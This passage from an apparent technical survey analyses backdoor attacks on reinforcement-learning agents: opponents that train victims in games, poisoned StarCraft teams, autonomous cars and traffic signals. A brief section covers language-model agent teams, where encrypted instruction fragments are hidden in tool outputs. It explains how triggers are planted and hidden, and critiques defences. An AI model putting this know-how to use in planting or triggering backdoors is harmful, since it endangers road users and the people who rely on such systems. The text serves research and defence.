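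The rate of 3% also makes the interference sound smaller than it is. At that rate, the opponent plays normally for only about 33 steps at a time on average. Suppose the trigger then takes 4 steps, the victim's response 1 and the deliberate loss 20. An obedient victim would spend

$$\frac{4 + 1 + 20}{33 + 4 + 1 + 20} \approx 43\%$$

of its training facing an opponent that isn't trying to win. A disobedient one would spend about 13%. The durations are invented, but the direction isn't in doubt: the better the attack works, the more practice the victim loses. That may be part of the reason why its ordinary play suffers.

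It also means that the training log contains more evidence than one would expect from the 3% figure. The opponent plays badly for long stretches that begin after one particular response by the victim. Someone who compares how often the opponent concedes after each of the victim's actions might find the pattern without knowing the trigger. The attacker can make this harder by conceding less often, but this weakens the incentive.

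### Compared with TrojDRL and BACKDOORL

In exchange for needing less access than the two older attacks, the Supply-Chain Backdoor gives its attacker less control over what the victim learns.

| | TrojDRL | BACKDOORL | Supply-Chain Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the victim learns the behaviour | The attacker alters its observations and rewards | The attacker trains it to imitate recorded games | The opponent concedes points when it obeys |
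| What follows the trigger | The target action | An attempt to lose the game | The target action or a short sequence |
| How the attacker triggers it | By altering the image | By moving | By moving |
| What limits the choice of target | The bonus must outweigh the lost future reward | The network must be able to imitate it | The conceded points must outweigh its cost |

The last row shows what each attacker's access makes possible. BACKDOORL can teach a victim to ruin its own chances of winning because imitation ignores reward. The other two attacks must make the target action rewarding, since their victims learn by trying to score. TrojDRL's attacker can set the reward to whatever value is needed, as long as nobody checks the range. A supplied opponent can reward the victim only by conceding points in the game, and in Surround or Pong it can concede only one at a time.

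Published figures allow only a rough comparison of the attacks' strength, because the set-ups differ in many ways, including how often the trigger appeared. When Yu and colleagues attacked a Pong agent with TrojDRL, its return fell from 16.9 to 2.1. The Pong agent attacked by Liu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, lost at most 37% of its return. A company that has ruled out tampering with its rewards and observations has ruled out the more destructive attack, but is still exposed to the more plausible one, through an opponent's moves.

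BACKDOORL remains the standard test for defences in competitive games. In 2026, *PolicyGuard* called it the only existing attack of this kind, although the Supply-Chain Backdoor had appeared a year earlier. Yu and colleagues mention the newer attack but evaluate their defence on BACKDOORL. These papers therefore test whether a defence can detect a robot that suddenly tries to lose, which is much more conspicuous than a Pong player briefly moving its paddle the wrong way.

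The obvious remedies also have limits. Wang and colleagues found that further training on normal games weakened their backdoor in three of the four games but didn't remove it. Adding varied opponents didn't prevent the Supply-Chain Backdoor.

### More players, teammates and continuous actions

With more players, the attacker controls a smaller part of the game. In the four-player volleyball version of Pong, where the supplied agent is the victim's teammate, the backdoor still reduced the victim's score by about 5 points.

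A teammate can't reward the victim by throwing away points, as an opponent can, because the victim loses those points too. It has to play well after the victim obeys, or badly after it disobeys. Playing badly punishes disobedience instead of rewarding obedience, and it worsens the team's results each time. A developer watching the training curve would see a slow learner or a poor partner, and might replace the partner.

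Liu and colleagues also extended the attack to continuous actions, as in robot control. The attacker then has to choose how close an action must be to the target to earn a reward. A wide tolerance lets the victim earn its first rewards early but teaches an imprecise response, while a narrow one would teach a precise response if the victim ever found it. A supplied opponent could scale its rewards, as Daze scales its punishments, by conceding more readily the closer the victim comes to the target. It would need a detector that can estimate the size of a movement as well as recognise its type, which is harder when it can see only the victim's motion.

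## Backdoors in cooperative teams

In a two-player game, an opponent can profit as soon as the victim plays badly. A team is harder to defeat this way because its other members may win without the victim. An attacker can therefore corrupt every member, or corrupt one so that it makes the others perform worse.

| Attack | Policies that carry the backdoor | What triggers it | How they learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
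| MARNet | Every agent's | A change to the environment | Forced bad actions and altered team rewards |
| Chen and colleagues | Those of the triggering agent's teammates | One teammate's actions | Reversed team rewards |
| One4All | One agent's | A distance | Rewards for a target action |
| BLAST | One agent's | An enemy unit's positions and moves | Rewards for misleading its teammates |

### MARNet corrupts the whole team

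Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe MARNet as the first study of backdoors in cooperative teams. MARNet's trigger is a change to the environment, such as a pattern added to the map. When agents see the trigger during training, the attacker uses an expert model trained beforehand to choose the worst actions and makes the agents take them. The attacker also alters the team's reward so that these actions appear beneficial.

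The attack benefits from both forcing the agents' actions and changing their rewards. If eight agents with six actions each explored at random, they would all pick their worst action together only about once in 1.7 million steps. Forcing the actions gives the learner many more examples of the whole team failing. But the team would still experience the consequences, as with the overridden actions in TrojDRL, so the attacker has to change the rewards too.

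An agent misbehaves only if it sees the trigger. Each agent sees only part of the map, so the attacker may have to show the trigger several times. The misbehaviour starts as soon as an agent sees the trigger, so someone reviewing the logs can check what was in view when it began.

The attacker must still be able to change the environment after deployment. Most outsiders can't do this in a video game, but in some other settings they might. Fang and colleagues mention a 2023 attack on agents that manage radio spectrum. That attack also corrupts every agent, but its trigger is a radio signal, which an outsider with a transmitter might be able to send.

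### A teammate that learns when to trigger the others

Chen, Qiu and Zhang's 2022 attack does not require changing the environment. The attacker is a contractor who trains the team on a cloud platform and can change the team's rewards and the agents' actions, but not their observations. After delivering the trained team, the attacker controls one member, whose actions trigger the backdoor in all the others.

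Fang and colleagues describe this as an attack on a single backdoored agent, but the original attack also trains the teammates to misbehave. Replacing only the agent that gave the signal would therefore leave the backdoor in the rest of the team.

The main difficulty in backdooring a team is that teammates often can't see the agent that is trying to trigger them. Suppose a teammate observes the same thing in an ordinary episode and a triggered one, but shooting at the enemy earns 1 point in the first and, because the attacker reverses the reward, −1 in the second. If both kinds of episode are equally common, the average reward for shooting is zero, and the teammate doesn't learn either the normal behavior or the backdoored one.

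Chen and colleagues saw this problem when they adapted two older attacks to StarCraft teams. One triggered at a random moment and then reversed the rewards, and its results varied widely between training runs. The other, BACKDOORL, teaches by imitation. Its teams kept winning ordinary games but often failed to collapse when triggered, probably because examples of good play outweighed examples of bad play for similar observations. Ten trigger actions worked better than five.

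Their own attack measures how much each trigger changes what the teammates see. It uses two small networks that turn an observation $o$ into a list of numbers. One network, $\bar{E}$, has random weights that never change. The other, $E$, learns to copy its output, but only on observations from ordinary episodes. The distance between the two outputs is therefore small for familiar observations and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones:

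$$r_{obs}(o) = \lVert E(o;\theta) - \bar{E}(o) \rVert_2$$

A third network, the trigger policy, decides when the attacker's agent should act. At step $t$, it receives the reward

$$r^{tri}_t = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_{obs}(o_{k,t+1}) - \alpha d_t$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $i$ is the attacker's agent, and $d_t$ is 1 if it triggers and 0 if it doesn't. The cost $\alpha$ is the average unfamiliarity in the sampled episodes. Triggering pays only if it makes the teammates' later observations unusual enough to cover that cost, so the agent learns to wait for moments when its teammates will notice. When the researchers replaced the unfamiliarity scores with random numbers, training became unstable and neither the ordinary nor the triggered behaviour was reliable.

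The attack was weaker when the attacker controlled a marine because the difference between the marine's ordinary and triggered observations stayed close to zero throughout training.

The attacker's agent sabotages its team only when the timing is good and a one-bit signal is on. The signal comes from outside or from a built-in timer, and it keeps the agent from misbehaving during acceptance tests. The agent's network has an extra input for whether both conditions are met, which its teammates' networks lack. A buyer could notice this by comparing the networks' structures, without knowing anything about the trigger. Checking for negative rewards might also expose the backdoor, because the attack reverses the rewards and the StarCraft team otherwise earns only zero or positive ones.

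### How much of the damage comes from the backdoor?

Chen and colleagues also had the attacker's agent trigger clean teammates. They tried the attack from two kinds of unit in the mixed team described earlier. Each figure in the table is the average return over 128 episodes.

| Team and attacker's unit | Clean team | Attacker triggers clean teammates | Attacker triggers backdoored teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
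| Three agents (map 3s_vs_3z) | 18.7 | 6.9 | 0.05 |
| Eight agents (map 8m) | 18.7 | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| Mixed team, marauder | 19.2 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Mixed team, medivac | 19.2 | 12.3 | 1.1 |

The paper concludes that clean teammates don't react much to the trigger and keep trying to win. That may be true, but their return still fell by 36% to 63%. The attacker's agent also trained on reversed rewards, so it was presumably playing to lose. The backdoor in the teammates accounts for the remaining drop of 6 to 11 points.

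One hostile member can seriously weaken a clean team. Adding the backdoor lowers the team's return further, to close to zero, which means the team hardly hurts the enemy at all.

Chen, Qiu and Zhang published a journal version, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*, in early 2026. It adds a study of defences to the original attack.

### One poisoned agent

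One4All (2023) reduced the number of corrupted policies to one. Yu and colleagues describe two versions of the attack, SNPA and TAPA, which manipulate a single agent's observations or reward function. According to Fang and colleagues, the trigger is a distance condition, and the victim learns to respond to it with a specified action that makes the team's task fail.

The BLAST paper criticises One4All for ignoring how agents influence one another. Agents in a team learn to coordinate during training, so when one makes a mistake, the others may compensate for it. They may also respond by making mistakes of their own, which is what BLAST tries to cause.

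### BLAST: an enemy's moves as the trigger

BLAST first appeared in 2025, and Fang and colleagues published the journal version in 2026. The attacker, who is either a participant in joint training or a contractor, can change some of the training observations and rewards but not the network's structure.

The trigger has two parts:

$$\mathcal{T} = (\Psi, \zeta)$$

The logical formula $\Psi$ specifies where an enemy unit stands relative to the victim at each of several time steps, and $\zeta$ is the list of moves the enemy makes. Both must match, so an enemy that makes the right moves in the wrong place won't trigger the backdoor if the victim has learned the trigger exactly.

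In the StarCraft example from the first section, the enemy steps west and east between two narrow bands of horizontal distance from the victim, and has to stay almost level with it. Yu, Yan and Liu used the same pattern in their 2024 paper, an earlier version of BLAST, but gave the distances as 8.8 to 9.0 and 6.1 to 6.3. Dividing these by 9, a unit's sight range in this benchmark, gives the bands in the later paper. The enemy therefore steps in from the edge of the victim's view and back again, and some of the victim's teammates may never see it.

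To plant the backdoor, the attacker starts with a trained clean team and does the following:

1. The attacker freezes every policy except the victim's, so the teammates stop learning.
2. In a small share of episodes, 5% on two of the maps and 2% on the third, the attacker looks for an enemy unit in the right starting position. It takes control of that unit, performs the trigger and returns the unit to its normal script.
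3. For the next 20 or 40 time steps, depending on the map, the attacker replaces the victim's reward with a malicious one.
4. At all other times, the victim receives the team's genuine reward.

Fang and colleagues attribute the attack's success against several detectors to the delay between trigger and misbehaviour. In the published algorithm, however, the malicious reward starts as soon as the trigger is complete, so a reviewer who looks back a few steps from the first odd action would still find the trigger.

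### Teaching one agent to mislead the others

The simplest malicious reward would reverse the team's own. Yu, Yan and Liu did this in a way that keeps the reward within its normal range:

$$r^e_t = R_{max} + R_{min} - R_t$$

If genuine rewards run from 0 to 20, reversing them turns a reward of 20 into 0 and a reward of 5 into 15. The reversed reward, combined with a bonus for changing the teammates' actions, reduced the win rate by up to 91.6%. Fang and colleagues kept the bonus but replaced the reversed reward with a measure of how close the teammates are to failure.

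To find out what failure looks like, the attacker records many games by the clean team, and optionally some with random play, and finds the step with the lowest team reward. What each agent observed immediately after that step becomes its failure observation, $o_i^{fail}$. If the victim is agent $k$, its failure-state reward is

$$r_t^{FS} = -\sum_{i \neq k} \lVert \hat{o}_{i,t+1} - o_i^{fail} \rVert_2$$

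where $\hat{o}_{i,t+1}$ is what teammate $i$ observes after the victim's action. The reward rises as the teammates' observations become more like the ones that accompanied failure.

This way of choosing a failure state seems crude for StarCraft. The team earns no reward on any step when it doesn't damage an enemy, including while it walks towards the battle, so many harmless steps could tie for the lowest reward. The algorithm doesn't specify how to choose among them.

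The bonus for changing the teammates' actions is

$$r_t^{AD} = \sum_{i \neq k} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{a}_{i,t+1} \neq a_{i,t+1}\right]$$

Here $a_{i,t+1}$ is what teammate $i$ would do next if the victim behaved normally, and $\hat{a}_{i,t+1}$ is what it does after the victim's malicious action. If three of seven teammates change their next action, the bonus is 3.

To calculate it, the attacker has to run the simulation twice from the same state. The attacker first lets the clean version of the victim act and records how the teammates respond, then restores the simulator and the agents' memories, lets the backdoored version act, and compares the teammates' responses. This requires a simulator that can save and reload its state and working copies of every teammate's policy. A contractor would normally have both, but a participant in joint training might not.

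The idea for this bonus comes from *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), which describes an attack without a backdoor. One hostile agent learns to steer the majority towards an outcome that is bad for all of them. The attack counts the hostile agent's influence on the others but not their influence on it. It worked in simulation and on a real robot swarm.

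BLAST rescales both rewards to the range of the genuine one and combines them:

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\, r_t^{FS} + \lambda\, r_t^{AD}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. Because of the rescaling, a filter for rewards outside the normal range wouldn't catch this attack.

### Results in StarCraft

The three maps have teams of eight, three and five agents. The last column shows the relative fall in win rate that Fang and colleagues report. The first row is the example worked through earlier.

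| Map | Algorithm | Clean team wins | Backdoored team wins, no trigger | Backdoored team wins, trigger | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 96.7% |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 81.1% |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 100% |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 86.5% |
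| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 95.5% |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 83.0% |

The attack did the most damage in the team of three, where the victim is a third of the team. With VDN and QMIX, that team won no games in which the trigger appeared, and its return fell below 3. The larger teams still earned a return of about 10.

MAPPO teams were less affected, but they still lost most of their triggered games, with win rates falling by 81% to 87% in relative terms. The paper calls MAPPO somewhat more robust without explaining why. The backdoor was also easier to notice in MAPPO teams, because their win rate without the trigger fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 points for the others. A tester with a clean team for comparison would usually detect the 7-point difference on the 2s3z map after about 200 games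 with each team.

These results don't show how much BLAST gains from misleading the teammates. That would require a comparison with an agent that stops fighting or plays to lose. Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that such an agent could do nearly as much harm. On the 8m map with QMIX, their hostile agent reduced a clean team's return to 8.9, while BLAST reduced it to 9.7. The comparison is rough because the two agents misbehaved for different lengths of time. A company can measure its exposure by running its team with one agent idle, then with one agent trained to lose.

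### How the team loses

Fang and colleagues examined recordings of triggered games on the 8m and 2s3z maps. The victim leaves the main battle but stays where its teammates can see it. Some teammates respond by moving to worse positions, exposing the rest to enemy fire. All the teammates die, followed by the victim.

The clean team wins by concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time. After the trigger, the teammates spread their attacks across several targets, shoot less and move more. Spreading attacks keeps enemies alive longer, so they can shoot more. Suppose eight agents face eight enemies, each enemy takes eight hits to kill, everyone shoots once per round, and no agent dies. If the agents concentrate their fire, one enemy dies each round, and the enemies get $8 + 7 + \dots + 1 = 36$ shots. If each agent picks a different target, all eight enemies survive until the eighth round and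 get 64 shots.

The teammates have clean policies and make these mistakes because they are reacting to an ally as they learned to. The agent to investigate is the one that left the battle first, even though it survived the longest. Someone watching a replay might instead blame the teammates, since they make most of the visible errors.

### Changing the weight between the two rewards

To see which reward matters more, Fang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for a team trained with VDN:

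| Reward used | $\lambda$ | Relative fall in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure states only | 0 | 84.4% |
| Equal weight | 0.5 | 96.7% |
| Changed actions only | 1 | 16.4% |

Most of the attack's effect comes from pushing the teammates towards failure states. The bonus for changing their actions is weak alone, probably because it counts any change, including a harmless switch from one target to another. It also measures changes only one step ahead. Chen, Qiu and Zhang had already rejected this kind of comparison for their own attack, partly because it misses effects that appear several steps later.

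The bonus does add about 12 percentage points when the attacker combines it with the failure-state reward. The bonus may help the victim learn early in training which of its actions the teammates respond to.

### The Pursuit game

BLAST also works in Pursuit, a game without combat in which eight agents chase ten evaders across a grid. Agents that completely surround an evader earn 5 points each, and every agent loses 0.01 points per time step. An evader near the victim triggers the backdoor by walking in a small square, moving west, south, east and then north.

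With both VDN and QMIX, the return in triggered episodes fell during training, while the return in ordinary episodes recovered to its original level. The paper shows these results as training curves and gives no success rate, so they can't be compared numerically with the StarCraft results.

It also follows individual agents through one game, with and without the trigger. The rewards of all the clean agents fell during the 40-step attack period, and most didn't recover quickly afterwards because the victim had drawn some of them into poor positions, and they needed time to get back to the remaining evaders. In this game, the backdoor delayed the team rather than defeating it, so a monitor that checks only whether the agents eventually catch every evader might miss the attack.

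### Co-Trojan: a backdoor in fragments

The attacks above assume that one party controls enough of the training to plant a complete backdoor. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* divides the work among several attackers. Its method, called Co-Trojan, targets agents that learn separately and share their policies. They don't form a team in one game. Each trains in its own environment, and then all of them average their action probabilities:

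$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Every participant continues training from this shared policy. Each attacker contributes a policy containing one fragment of the backdoor, and the averaging is supposed to assemble the fragments in everyone's policy. The honest participants therefore end up with a backdoor even though nobody tampered with their training.

The paper introduces the idea with a maze in which an obstacle blocks the shortest path. Two attackers each train in a maze with only half of the obstacle, a different half for each. Neither half blocks the path completely, so each attacker's policy resembles an honest one. An agent that learns from both policies takes the long way round, even in a maze with no obstacle. Since the detour doesn't need a trigger, this demonstration is closer to ordinary poisoning than to a backdoor.

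The full method looks for directions in which the observations hardly vary during normal play. In a video game, these could be pixels that almost never change. The complete trigger $f$ changes the observation only in those directions. The attackers divide the directions among themselves, and each trains a policy that responds to its own part of the trigger, $f_i$.

The proof makes three assumptions:

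- In normal play, observations stay within a fixed range along the rarely used directions.
- The trigger acts only along those directions, and the size of a triggered observation is at most $B$ on average.
- The backdoored policy is smooth, meaning that moving an observation by a distance $x$ changes the action probabilities by at most $Lx$ in total.

The proof also takes for granted that the participants' local policies converge to a common one. It then bounds the difference between the intended backdoor and the assembled one:

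$$\left\lVert \pi(s_t + f) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(s_t + f_i)\right\rVert \leq 2LB$$

The bound is too loose to support the paper's claim that the assembled policy is guaranteed to approximate the intended one accurately. It doesn't shrink with more training or more attackers. The total difference between two sets of action probabilities can't exceed 2, so when $LB$ is 1 or more, the inequality holds for any two policies.

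When $LB$ is smaller, the theorem has another problem. If ordinary observations are also no larger than $B$, the trigger can move an observation by at most $2B$, so by the smoothness assumption it can change the action probabilities by at most $2LB$. A policy that ignored the trigger would satisfy the same bound, so the theorem can't be used to tell a successful attack from a failed one.

Honest participants could also dilute the backdoor. If two attackers among ten participants always choose the target action after the trigger, and the other eight never do, the average policy chooses it only 20% of the time. Repeated rounds of sharing and training might raise or lower that figure.

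The experiments provide better evidence than the proof. In the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, Co-Trojan's triggered agents missed balls or steered their submarine into uncontrolled dives. The trigger clearly lowered their scores, with an effect similar to TrojDRL's. Both games are single-player, and the results are again training curves. The paper's argument that a fragment is harder to detect than a whole backdoor is plausible, but comparing game scores doesn't test it.

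### Teams of language-model agents

Researchers have recently applied distributed triggers to teams of language models. Unlike policies trained by reward in a game, these models exchange written messages and use software tools, so a trigger can be a piece of text, and the harm can be a false answer or a malicious program. In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) presented an attack that hides encrypted fragments of a malicious instruction in the outputs of several agents' tools. The fragments combine and run only after the team has finished its task. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) rebuilt this attack with five language models and two sets of tools to study whether a monitor could catch it early. In *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (2026), the backdoor is in a language model's weights and activates once enough different agents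 have supplied a certain kind of evidence. No single message is sufficient, just as no single movement can complete BLAST's trigger. But success rates in one setting don't apply to the other, because a StarCraft agent responds to positions and health points and can't read a message or run a program.

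## Backdoors in traffic control and driving

A car following another must react to the lead car's speed and the gap between them, and the lead driver can change both. If the following car's policy has a backdoor, the lead driver can trigger it without touching a sensor, much as an enemy unit in BLAST triggers the backdoor in its victim by taking up certain positions. Slowing down a little is legal and leaves no patch on the road for an investigator to find. Triggering the backdoor can also benefit the lead driver, for example through an insurance claim or a shorter wait at a junction.

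Most studies put one learning agent among vehicles that follow fixed rules. The results therefore show how another road user could trigger a backdoor, but not how a group of learning vehicles would react.

### A ring road with one learned driver

When people try to drive around a circular track at the same speed, small differences soon grow into waves of braking, even though nothing blocks the road. Drivers react late when the car ahead slows, so they have to brake harder than it did. A single autonomous car can remove these stop-and-go waves by driving smoothly.

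In *Stop-and-Go* (2020, revised 2021), Wang, Sarkar and colleagues hid a backdoor in a car trained to smooth traffic. Their simulation has 21 vehicles on a ring road 230 metres long. One learns, and the others follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people adjust their speed to the gap ahead. The learner observes only itself and the car in front. Its reward is highest when all the vehicles drive close to a desired speed and rarely speed up or slow down. Without the backdoor, the controller took about 50 seconds to turn heavy stop-and-go traffic into a steady flow at about 3.8 metres per second (14 km/h).

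The attacker supplies the finished controller. To build it, the attacker records the clean controller's actions in 80,000 ordinary situations, adds 800 trigger situations paired with harmful accelerations, and retrains the network on both. As in BACKDOORL, the network learns by copying examples.

### Choosing a trigger from the physics of traffic

Each trigger is a combination of the two cars' speeds and the distance between them. The attacker first rules out combinations that real traffic can't produce, such as a speed no car reaches or a gap that would mean the cars had already collided. Among the rest, the attacker looks for those where a bad response does the most harm.

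For the congestion attack, the autonomous car should be moving at about 4 m/s with another car close behind it. If the autonomous car suddenly brakes, the driver behind has to brake even harder, which starts a congestion wave. A second trigger, at a lower speed, makes the autonomous car accelerate again, which strengthens the wave. On the one-lane road, the controller can't observe the car behind, so the attacker has to rely on dense traffic.

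In the other attack, which the paper calls an insurance attack, the attacker drives in front and makes the autonomous car run into them. In many countries, the driver behind is always at fault in such a collision. The attacker picks a moment when they are driving too fast for the gap ahead of them, so that it looks natural for them to brake. The malicious acceleration $a$ must then be large enough to close the distance $d$ within a short time $\tau$:

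$$v_{AV}\,\tau + a\,\tau^2 > d + v_{lead}\,\tau$$

Here $v_{AV}$ and $v_{lead}$ are the speeds of the autonomous car and the attacker's car, and the paper adds a 5 cm margin to the right-hand side. In the typical one-lane trigger, the autonomous car travels at 4.02 m/s and the attacker's car at 1.99 m/s, with 2.36 m between them. With $a = 0.66$ m/s² and $\tau = 1$ second, the left side is 4.68 m and the right side is 4.35 m. Constant acceleration actually adds only $\frac{1}{2}a\tau^2$, which reduces the left side to 4.35 m, so the cars would touch after almost exactly one second.

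If the car kept its speed, it would hit the attacker after about 1.2 seconds, so the backdoor causes harm mainly by preventing the car from braking.

### Results on one lane and two

The table shows the situation that triggered each attack and how the backdoored and clean controllers responded.

| Attack | Autonomous car's speed | Attacker's speed | Distance | Backdoored controller | Clean controller |
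|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, one lane | 3.99 m/s | 3.64 m/s | 13.45 m | brakes at 2.1 m/s² | accelerates at 0.18 m/s² |
| Crash, one lane | 3.99 m/s | 2.23 m/s | 2.17 m | accelerates at 0.78 m/s² | brakes at 2.98 m/s² |
| Crash, two lanes | 3.80 m/s | 1.81 m/s | 2.08 m | accelerates at 0.09 m/s² | brakes at 0.98 m/s² |

In the congestion attack, the car braked at 155 seconds and accelerated again at 160. Waves reappeared at around 180 seconds, and some vehicles stopped completely. The waves travel away from the attacker, so an investigator would have trouble finding where the jam started.

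The one-lane crash attack worked in all 20 simulations, which began from different starting conditions, but this result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. The crash also brought the whole ring to a halt. On the two-lane road, with 21 vehicles in each lane, the clean controller smooths both lanes by switching rapidly between them. The crash there blocked one lane and caused stop-and-go waves in the other.

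The clean controller faced the same manoeuvre and avoided the collision, so the crash came from the backdoor. The BACKDOORL experiments lacked this control.

In the two-lane test, the attacker aimed for an acceleration of 0.69 m/s², but the car reached only 0.09 m/s². The car still crashed. A tester who required a close match with the target action would record this attack as a failure, so the crash rate is the more useful measure for driving.

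### Hiding the trigger in ordinary traffic

The paper checks whether its triggers would stand out using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of a dataset, relative to how the data normally vary. The threshold, set to include 99% of the genuine data, was 26.98. The congestion trigger had a distance of 15.48 and the crash trigger 8.8, so neither would count as an outlier. But this threshold is very permissive, since it would be between 3 and 4 if speeds and gaps followed a bell curve. The genuine data must include many extreme situations, probably from the heavy traffic before the controller takes over, and these make a trigger harder to detect.

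Wang, Sarkar and colleagues also tried two detection methods designed for image classifiers. Spectral signatures flags samples that stand out along the direction in which the network's internal representations vary most, but the trigger samples were mixed in with the genuine ones. Activation clustering splits the network's internal activations into two groups and measures how cleanly they separate. The separation score was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for genuine data, so this method didn't detect the poisoning either. Both methods need the training data, which the buyer of a finished controller wouldn't normally have.

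A trigger that resembles ordinary traffic may occur by accident. The backdoored controller earned an average reward of 468.2 when nobody triggered it, compared with 469.2 for the clean one, a difference of 0.2%. That comparison covers three 400-second runs, or 20 minutes of driving, and a car in daily use would meet far more situations. A buyer could look for the backdoor by running the controller for thousands of simulated hours in dense traffic and examining each time it accelerates towards a slower car nearby.

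The paper also argues that an attacker doesn't need more trigger samples for more complicated traffic systems. Its proof bounds the error in estimating quantities such as drivers' reaction times. With the 800 samples used in the experiments, the bound allows an average error of up to 93% of each quantity's range, so the proof can't explain why 800 were enough.

### A traffic light that favours one driver

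A learned traffic light is normally trained to reduce the waiting time of all vehicles around an intersection. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) describes an attack triggered by a special way of driving. When someone drives this way, the controller takes only that driver's waiting time into account. The paper reports that the attack is effective and has a negligible effect on the signal's normal operation. The paper studies a controller at an intersection, rather than a network of signals that learn together.

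An invented example shows what changes. Suppose the attacker waits alone on a side street while 12 cars approach on the main road. Switching the light now would save the attacker 30 seconds and cost each of the others 10. A clean controller compares the totals and leaves the light alone, because the switch would add

$$12 \times 10 - 30 = 90$$

seconds of waiting. After the trigger, the 120 seconds no longer count, so the light changes.

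This is harder to notice than a crash. Each of the other drivers loses a few seconds, and lights often change at inconvenient moments anyway. Delays across the city would grow slightly, and only if the attacker used the trigger often. A tester could compare one car's waiting time with and without unusual driving, on both the suspect controller and a clean one.

### Lying to an honest traffic light

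Drivers can also gain time from a traffic signal that nobody has tampered with. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) studied a group of connected cars that send false information to a signal to shorten their own journeys. The attack works because the signal bases its decisions on what nearby vehicles report.

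The attackers use reinforcement learning to coordinate their lies to a traffic signal whose policy is already trained. The group saved more time when the cars coordinated than when each lied for its own benefit. The benefit of colluding fell as more cars joined, perhaps because they began to compete for the same green light. Qu, Tang and Ma left open whether the attack works on other kinds of learned controller and what it would cost in practice.

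The two attacks need different remedies. A city can catch and ignore false reports by comparing them with data from road sensors or cameras. That check wouldn't stop the backdoor, because the attacker actually drives in the way that triggers it, so the reports are true. Retraining the controller from clean data might remove the backdoor, but the new controller would still act on false reports.

If a traffic signal keeps favouring one car, an investigator can first check whether the car's reported position was accurate. If it was, the investigator can then replay the same traffic to an independently trained controller.

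### Several cars as one trigger

Later attacks used more elaborate triggers. *Don't Watch Me* (2022) spread them over both space and time, and reported a success rate above 98.5% with ordinary performance changing by less than 3.1%.

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the movements of two cars as the trigger. In the simplest version, the two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side, and the victim then suddenly turns left or brakes. The victim is the only agent that learns, and the attackers' cars follow programmed rules.

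To produce the trigger, the attacker writes down where each car must be and when, in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. For two cars passing together, the condition is

$$\Phi = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{2} \mathbf{F}_{[t_i^s,\, t_i^e]}\; \mu^i_{reach}$$

where $\mu^i_{reach}$ means that car $i$ is inside its target region, $\mathbf{F}$ means that this must happen at some point in the time window, and $\bigwedge$ means that both cars must succeed. A program scores each simulated attempt. If the score isn't positive, the attacker changes the cars' starting positions and speeds at random and tries again.

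The attacker then alters the actions and rewards in these episodes and adds them to the victim's training data. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a car driving an easy route always reached its destination without the trigger. With the trigger, it failed every time for two of the three patterns and 90% of the time for the third, in which one car brakes while the other overtakes. On the hard route, that pattern caused a failure only 56% of the time. Triggers that need more coordination seem harder for the victim to learn.

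The attacker in the paper is assumed to be an outside company that labels driving data. Such companies do label well-known datasets, but marking cars and pedestrians in a recording wouldn't normally let them change the recorded steering or the rewards. Someone who assembles the whole dataset is a more plausible attacker.

At first, even a single passing car could set off the backdoor, and the victim failed in 78% to 100% of tests with near misses, which are movements similar to the trigger. The researchers reduced this to at most 13% by adding an equal number of near-miss episodes in which the victim drives correctly. A defender who tests movements similar to a suspected trigger may therefore find a backdoor made without these episodes but miss one made with them.

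Chen, Feng and colleagues also tested two defences during training. Smoothing the recorded trajectories reduced failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the target action was braking, but prevented none when the target action was turning left. The other defence, which limited the size of each training update and added noise, prevented no failures for either action.

### The same trick on a simple cruise controller

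Backdoors can be planted in controllers that don't use neural networks. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara et al., 2026) attacks the classical controllers that many cars use for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. These controllers have only a few adjustable numbers, which engineers tune using recorded driving data. By altering the data, the attacker makes the controller overreact to disturbances at one particular frequency.

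The trigger is a car that speeds up and slows down at that frequency. In the paper's illustration, the attacker cuts in ahead of an innocent driver, who is driving between the attacker and the victim. The victim then crashes into the innocent driver. An investigator who looks only at the two damaged cars would miss the attacker's car, which caused the crash.

The attack on cruise control caused a crash every time, while the same attacker couldn't cause any crashes with a clean controller. An automated search for dangerous situations found only one crash in 30 trials, presumably because it had little chance of trying the right rhythm. An engineer can look for this weakness more directly by making the car ahead speed up and slow down at many frequencies and measuring how strongly the controller responds to each.

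These controllers don't learn from rewards, so the success rate isn't evidence about a learned driving policy. But the study matters to a company that replaces a suspect neural network with a conventional controller, because tampered data can corrupt that controller too.

### Vehicles that train together

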